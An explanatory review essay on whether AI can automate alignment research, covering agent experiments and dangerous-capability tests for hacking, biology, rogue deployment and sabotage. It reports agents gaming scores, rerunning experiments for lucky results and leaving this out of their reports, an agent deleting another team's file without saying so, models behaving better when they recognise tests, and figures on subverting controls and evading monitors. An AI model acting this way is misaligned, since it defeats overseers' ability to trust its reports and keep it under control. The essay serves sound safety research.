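Alignment researchers can examine everything a model does and look inside it, and they often need much less computing power than capabilities researchers do. So if a shortage of computing power holds research back, as it does in Cotra's growth model, alignment research might gain more than capabilities research from the same extra labour. Carlsmith mentions an exception. If ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, produced schemers, researchers would have to experiment with pre-training itself, which could quickly become expensive.

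The window would exist even if AI sped up AI research as a whole much more than safety research. The Alignment Roadmap roughly estimates a 15-fold speed-up for the former and a fivefold speed-up for the latter. At those rates, a company would do five times as much alignment research each month than it would without AI, but only a third as much for each step in capability. To make up the difference, it would have to slow down its capabilities work or move people and computing power to alignment.

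### Full automation leaves people out

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist and game theorist, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and so on. Suppose people start this process with an AI in charge of alignment research and then have no further involvement. The system they started is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. Because building it was the last alignment work that people did, Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms".

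Conitzer doubts that people could do that last piece of work well, because they don't yet know what they are preparing for. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which starting such a process would make sense. Some participants wanted better cybersecurity first. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI, or some assurance that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they were imagining very different futures, with some picturing a stronger version of today's AI and others an AI that acts directly in the physical world. In the strangest case, the AI thinks in concepts that people can't grasp, so they could no more give it a useful opinion than a dog could advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

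He allows a possible exception for an AI that could faithfully simulate people, since consulting the simulations would arguably be a way of getting more human input. But nobody can do this now, and a less faithful simulation would rely on the AI's own learned model of people. One would expect an AI that people had tried to align to contain such a model anyway, so using it as a check would be partly circular.

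Under Carlsmith's plan, an alignment MVP can still depend on human supervision. The research can run at full speed while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. Conitzer worries that such supervision would become a formality. He suspects that judges already tend to defer to computer systems that label a defendant high-risk, even though the systems are simple and the judges are experienced. People would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that an even more capable system is safe.

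Clymer accepts that human influence might come mainly at the start. In his proposal, people guide the agents while they can still judge the work, and the agents later watch one another for signs that their alignment is slipping. He is in effect betting that the last human contribution will be good enough, which Conitzer calls a "Hail Mary". Conitzer objects to a full handoff, but he thinks getting some help from highly capable AI is a good idea. His objection is a reason to stay in the window for as long as possible, but it isn't evidence that the window doesn't exist.

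### Three kinds of work, three windows

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment research into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. AI may become useful for each at a different time, which would give each its own window. Much of the debate over the window instead treats alignment research as one activity that AI either can or can't do.

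Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what they are looking for. It needs nearly the same skills as capabilities research, so AI will learn to do it at about the same time, and Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry it along. However, he counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work. An AI might be able to run almost any experiment but still need people to decide what is worth measuring. Africa holds a similar view and concludes that funders should stop paying for more people to run experiments and invest in senior researchers with good judgement.

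The window for conceptual research probably opens later, since there is no reliable sign of progress to train on. Cotton-Barratt suggests opening it sooner with carefully chosen training data and benchmarks for conceptual skill, though he warns that this could also help people develop dangerous technologies. He thinks that if people could automate conceptual research well, they would be close to automating the rest, because the same systems could work out how to do it.

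Direct alignment work is engineering that aims to make a particular AI more aligned. AI systems already do some of it, for instance by giving feedback on another model's answers during training, and they could also audit training data or supervise a model as it learns. In its most ambitious form, an AI that already cared about being aligned would take part in its own training and think about each change before accepting it. This would apply the AI's full intelligence to the problem, but it would be risky because people would have trouble knowing whether the AI had started out aligned enough for the process to make it more aligned.

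Direct work complicates Lermen's argument about scores. Cotton-Barratt thinks people might become better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. If so, optimizing hard for the best available score could give worse results than following the most promising training method. But nobody could be very confident in that method, and it might stop working with any new generation of AI. Cotton-Barratt therefore sees empirical and direct work mainly as ways to avoid catastrophe long enough to automate the rest.

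### The premises in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much ordinary experimental research can achieve. In his discussion with Gillen, Greenblatt guessed that a huge amount of it, done very well at the right time, might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Gillen thought this couldn't be right, because mistakes in carrying out the plan would add to the risk and the different methods would tend to work or fail together. Ten safety methods that each halve the risk, for example, would together reduce it far less than expected if one mistaken belief about AI would defeat them all.

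The sides also disagree about whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Supporters of a plan like the one Bowkis and colleagues describe hope that each step is small enough for Agent N to handle. Soares thinks some parts of the problem will require a theory of how minds work that is right on the first high-stakes attempt. Bumpers, a plan published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, relies by contrast on the hypothesis that if an early general AI is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this beforehand. Developers could then get alignment wrong several times, as long as they caught each failure before it was too late.

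Another disagreement is over what an AI is like if it isn't scheming. Clymer thinks AI systems only need to be about as earnest as human researchers, who mostly try to do their jobs, because replacing the humans would then leave the situation no worse. He expects developers can do better than that. Gillen thinks there are many possibilities between an earnest AI and a scheming one. An AI might not be sure what it wants, or its goals might depend heavily on its surroundings, and training that makes it look well behaved wouldn't necessarily change this. People have long experience of how humans change their minds, such as when a lawyer gives up the law to become a monk, but almost none of how an AI's goals might shift over years of independent research.

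## Experiments on whether AI can do alignment research

Researchers can test part of this dispute by giving AI agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks on their own) a research problem and comparing their results with people's. In studies from 2026, agents did useful alignment research when a computer could score the results, but did much worse when a person had to judge the quality of the research.

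### Problems with a score

People may someday have to train and supervise models more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels some examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. The agents look for a training method that makes the strong model perform as well as possible despite the wrong labels.

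The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using the weak model's labels recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Together, the copies used 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

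Some of their methods were simple. One trained the strong model on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, then continued training it more cautiously on the full set. This method scored 0.68, about three times the human result.

The agents still benefited from a little human direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score instead of four times. They also made less progress with a fixed workflow than when they could choose when to run a small test and when to commit to a large one.

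In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the more practical task of reducing ten failures that a deployed model could plausibly show, including deception, power seeking, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one GPU.

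The researchers scored each method on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, and then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another scores only 20%, whereas one that closes 40% on both scores 40%, so agents are rewarded for fixing the failure in general. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and banned agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour.

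The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. People had submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

### How strong the human competition was

Both comparisons make the agents look better than they are. The two people in the first experiment tuned existing methods, and at eight hours a day they would have worked about 112 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800.

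Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea but never saw its score, so they couldn't use the score to improve it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's general abilities, so the agents were compared with a low human baseline.

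The agents, by contrast, could try about 150 methods per failure and report the best. Some of that advantage is luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their measured scores varied randomly, the highest score would be more than 2.5 standard errors above the true value. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

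The researchers also tested whether human ideas would help the agents by starting 30 runs from a human idea and letting 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. An experienced researcher's opening suggestion seems to add little on problems like these, although people had already chosen the problem and the benchmarks.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test with a harder standard. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to improve on a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

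Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. In the full report, published under the same title (Owen, 2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

This test covers only one problem, from capabilities research. But agents didn't match people on it even though it had a score, so a score alone isn't enough. Agents may have done better in the alignment experiments because people had done less work on those problems. Agents can find easy gains on a problem that two people have worked on for a week, but it is harder for them to improve on a strong method and match a discovery that was worth publishing.

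### Whether the methods work elsewhere

An alignment method is of little use if it works only on the data used to develop it. Wen and colleagues applied the agents' two best chat methods to mathematics and coding. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

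The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they set it up poorly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's preferences. But the agents' ideas also tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets, so someone has to check whether the next model has those features.

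Chen and colleagues got better results by testing on a wider range of problems from the start. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The improvement remained when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better in almost all cases on Petri, an automated audit that uses difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimized for just one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

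Companies will want to use today's models to align more capable ones. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

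That result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only ten known failures. The unfinished model had also already received some training on alignment-relevant data. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains from their methods would survive extensive reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on such a method.

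### Cheating and misleading reports

Agents also looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them to find out. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting how often agents could check their scores helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten checks over hundreds of hours.

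Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from these cheating attempts. But the researchers looked for cheating only after each run, and their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

In Epoch AI's experiment, both models, Fable 5 and Sol, repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also overstated how original and useful their methods were.

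Cheating also affects measures of capability. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, and warned that Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the attempts in which it cheated.

People therefore have to check the work, which limits how much time agents can save. If checking a project takes a researcher a quarter of the time that doing it would, research can go at most four times as fast, even if the agent finishes its part instantly.

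### Questions without a score

Much research starts with a question and no agreed measure of progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table differ from the data a model is meant to handle.

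Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and GPU time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software running the agents, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof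 by example" fallacy.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws while the agents were working. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Some results were encouraging. The agent working on personas found that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, which the human experts thought might be interesting. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them, much better conduct than Epoch AI saw.

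Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team's core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have influenced the design. To check for a problem with the software, the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw mostly the same failures. The original authors had spent months on their papers, but extra time would probably not have helped the agents, which left much of their budget unused.

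METR asked models to design new ways to evaluate AI, which alignment research particularly needs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. Wen and colleagues had concluded that designing good evaluations, which people still have to do, would become the main bottleneck once agents could propose and test ideas cheaply.

### Why scored tasks succeed first

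Developers can use a score to train models as well as to test them, by rewarding whatever raises it. They have no comparable way to reward a model for choosing a good research question, because the question's value may take years to become clear and experts may disagree about it.

A score also lets agents make up for poor judgement with many attempts. Suppose each idea an agent tries has a 2% chance of beating the best human idea. The chance that at least one of 150 ideas beats it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The agent can use a reliable score to pick out the winner. Otherwise, somebody has to recognize the winner, and choosing at random would succeed only 2% of the time.

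This kind of search works best when experiments are fast. Running 150 half-hour attempts one after another takes about three days. Some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took a week, the same search would take almost three years, unless the developer paid to run many attempts at once. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research on such failures will improve more slowly than capabilities research, which usually gets faster feedback.

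The same caution applies to the latest time horizons. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon of a public model at 27 hours and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures come from largely software-based tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they were improving at tasks that are harder to score. But the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could do days of engineering and still chose a poor direction within the first few hours.

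### Judging arguments and research proposals

Conceptual work is harder to test because there is often no correct answer to compare with. One solution is to test whether models judge arguments as experts do. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,461 arguments on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk that experts have rated for quality. The index also includes two smaller tests. One checks whether a model's views are consistent, for instance that it never rates two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. The other asks multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

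A score of 0 on the index is what guessing would earn. Because expert ratings vary, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would get about 85 out of 100 on the arguments, which count for 60% of the total. With perfect scores on the other two tests, that judge would score about 91 overall (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). Claude Opus 5, the best model in August 2026, scored 73.6. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to approach the ceiling of 85 on the arguments in about a year.

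That trend is encouraging for using AI to review conceptual research. It is weaker evidence that AI can produce such research, because judging someone else's argument is easier than finding a new one. The index also partly measures how closely a model agrees with one researcher, who rated nearly all the arguments while others rated only some.

Models are weaker at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare proposals for experiments, and kept 92 pairs on which people tended to agree. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about plus or minus ten points, so it may have done little better than chance. This judgment matters for experimental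 work too, because a poor choice of experiment can waste the work that follows.

### Newer models

Developers release new models so often that any of these results could soon be out of date. The weak-to-strong experiment used Opus 4.6, and both the study of ten failures and the main tests on unpublished papers used Opus 4.8. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better on Epoch AI's task than models from a year earlier would have.

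They also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out after they had built the test. Both had probably seen the human paper in training, so the task no longer required them to discover anything. Astra got the highest score of any model, apparently by partly rebuilding the published method from memory without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the paper, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Models still had trouble carrying out a difficult idea even when they knew it.

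Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so tests of it may understate what Anthropic's staff can do with an unrestricted model. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one GPU. Fable 5 improved on the best known solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes. Fable 5 also tended to exploit loopholes in the task, which is the "specification gaming" in the title.

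Newer models are clearly better at scored work. Evidence of a similar change in open-ended research is much weaker, since METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful dates from November 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests on more papers with Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would show more directly whether the models' judgement is catching up.

### Whether AI has crossed the lower threshold

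AI is already useful for one kind of empirical alignment research, in which experiments are cheap and people have a trustworthy way to score the results. Agents can do in days what would take researchers weeks, at a small fraction of the cost. Both of the scored alignment experiments support this, even allowing for their weak human baselines. The methods still need testing on the models that developers want to align, and people still have to look for cheating.

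In open-ended empirical research, agents can take over much of the engineering but can't yet run a good project alone. A researcher who chooses the question, insists on proper data and decides when to start again could probably save a lot of time by leaving the rest to agents, though none of these studies measured how much.

A rough calculation suggests that AI's effect on alignment research as a whole is still modest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI speeds up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. The Alignment Roadmap guesses that safety research speeds up by that factor to the power of 0.6, which gives about 1.4. By Gillen's formula, automating about three tenths of the work would give the same speed-up. Both the 1.7 and the 0.6 are uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers probably have better access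 to AI than most people in the field.

AI has not crossed the lower threshold for conceptual research. Models can already criticize arguments fairly well, and their steady improvement suggests that they could become valuable reviewers within a year or so. But they are poor at choosing between research proposals, and they have not shown that they can devise useful new evaluations. A developer that wants more conceptual research now should use agents for experimental work so that its researchers have more time for conceptual work.

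## Tests of dangerous capability, and which skills arrive first

The skills that let an agent run alignment experiments can also help it break into computer networks, and an agent that works alone for days is harder to supervise. Developers and governments therefore test new models for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every area the institute tests. By late 2026, the best models had reached the highest danger level OpenAI sets for hacking. METR still judged models too limited to cause a catastrophe by sabotage, but it doubted that the developer's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

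These tests measure ability, often with a model's safeguards switched off, so a model can look very dangerous in a test and still pose a manageable risk in use.

### Hacking

The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities, is "Critical". One way for a model to reach it in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical in November 2026.

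Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's set of 95 short hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack and carry out many steps by itself.

For the short tasks, AISI calculates a time horizon at 80% reliability, stricter than METR's usual 50%. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. That raises the implied growth from 2.8 times a year to almost six. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

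Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. It gave the model's large increase in capabilities as the reason in the system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. It offered the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted safeguards for the most dangerous abilities before any public release, and that OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release.

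*Overview*, an independent summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time on a test of exploiting newly discovered flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The model also solved every task in Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges. No preset threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy required the company to hold the model back, so it based that decision on its judgement of these results.

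Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended network with an intentional entry point. A newer version of Claude Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard security practices, and its designers left no deliberate way in. Thesis9 reports the results, which AISI published on December 1, 2026:

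| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | |

Twelve successes in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the true success rate were below about 78%. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

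The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, so the result does not show whether a model could avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But the test may also understate the danger, since AISI expects the models can do more than this range required.

OpenAI's public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter safeguards than the one AISI tested, and only approved security users can get a more permissive version. AI hacking ability has reached the level OpenAI considers most dangerous, and the risk stays manageable only as long as these restrictions and the defences of possible targets hold.

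Restricting access to a model gives defenders only limited time to prepare. AISI found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, which anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If it stayed at four to seven months, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by about November 2026. Defenders would have only until then to find and fix flaws using Mythos Preview while it was restricted.

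### Biological weapons

Evaluators ask models expert questions about biology and run uplift trials, which compare how well people do at relevant tasks with and without a model's help. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical", the next level, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic also has a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which its *Risk Report* (2026) updated in August.

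Developers took precautions over biological risks before Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, also as a precaution.

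More recent public evidence is thin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons (reply reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He gave no figures, so his statement is a reason to take the risk seriously but does not show how much the models helped.

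Outsiders can more easily measure how well the safeguards hold. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security startup's tests, put the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with biological weapons despite its safeguards at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 25% for Astra and 47% for Neon. The real chance may be lower, because attempts may fail for the same reason and a developer can block a user who keeps trying. Getting a forbidden answer is also far from making a weapon, which takes materials and laboratory skill.

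### Autonomous operation and AI research

An AI system that escaped human control would have to keep itself running, obtain computing power and withstand attempts to shut it down. Tests measure smaller abilities that contribute to this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, covers self-replication and strategic deception, and examines how agents can change for the worse as they expand their own memory. Developers have not agreed on a level at which autonomy becomes dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed autonomous replication as something to study but set no threshold for it.

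METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company but outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, METR found that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have made it highly robust, so people could probably have found it and shut it down. The agents scored about 72% on a test of subverting controls, compared with about 90% for human experts. Monitoring caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios.

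A simple calculation suggests why lasting control is much harder than a brief escape. Suppose monitoring catches each forbidden action 80% of the time. An agent that needs only one of five actions to go unnoticed will succeed 67% of the time, while an agent that needs all five to go unnoticed will succeed about once in 3,000 tries. But if every action exploits the same blind spot, the second agent could do almost as well as the first.

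AI research is both a useful skill and a dangerous one, because it drives the capabilities loop. Anthropic's threshold is twice the pace of progress before AI assistance, and in August 2026 the company thought its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

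### Sabotage, and METR's review of Anthropic's case

An agent working inside an AI company might do poor safety research on purpose, or tamper with the company's code or with the training of later models. The *Risk Report* considers eight such pathways. In assessing whether its models could follow them, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate them and limit the harm they do. It does not rely on a single score for this assessment.

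Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because finding no serious misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it only if models cannot hide it.

METR reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

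The review was fairly brief, and its only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more for the window than the agreement itself. METR relied mostly on what Clymer and colleagues, writing about safety cases, call inability, meaning that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. That argument weakens with each more capable model. Confidence would then have to rest mainly on safeguards and on evidence about a model's motives, and METR found the evidence about motives inadequate.

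### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Tests of cheating measure whether a model will break rules when doing so helps it finish a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test, in which each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, achieves the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report the deletion.

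In December 2026, Gray Swan published rates for 20 models, including these:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Developers can clearly do a lot to reduce cheating, since leading models differ so much in how often they cheat. But even the lowest rate would produce many incidents at scale. An agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs would cheat about 800 times in 100,000 tasks.

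The rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so they can hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average suggests.

The test also does not measure scheming. An agent may take a shortcut because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, without having any hidden aim, and a scheming model might avoid cheating on ordinary tasks because people would notice. The cheating rates don't measure how much damage a model could do either, so a weak model that cheats often could be less dangerous than a strong one that rarely does.

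There is some reason to expect that a model that cheats on small tasks will also misbehave in more serious ways. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives this as a reason to take the results seriously. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) mentions an August study in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high cheating rate is therefore a warning sign, but a low rate is only weak evidence that a model can safely do important safety research unsupervised.

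### Why reassuring results are weak evidence

Cheating can also spoil tests of ability. A model that finds a loophole in a hard task can seem to have an ability it lacks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of AISI's hacking tests broke the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The US standards agency NIST warns that the problem may grow as models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

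Other problems make models look safer than they are. For example, models can recognise a test and behave better in it, as the probes of Mythos Preview suggested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and disagreed with the company mainly because such awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes.

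Even a few tests that a model doesn't recognise as tests are worth more than many that it does. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of the situations that a set of 100 tests imitates. If it recognised none of the tests, it would have a 0.6% chance of passing them all. If it recognised 90 of them and behaved well in those, it would have a 60% chance. Adding more tests that it recognises would not lower that chance.

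Tests can themselves be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests whose instructions described a simulation.

Saturated tests, on which models score close to the maximum, are a separate problem. A low score on a hard hacking test is evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A score near 100% provides no such evidence, but it also does not show how capable the model is. According to *Section 3* of the summary of Mythos Preview's system card, the model had saturated nearly all existing hacking benchmarks by April 2026.

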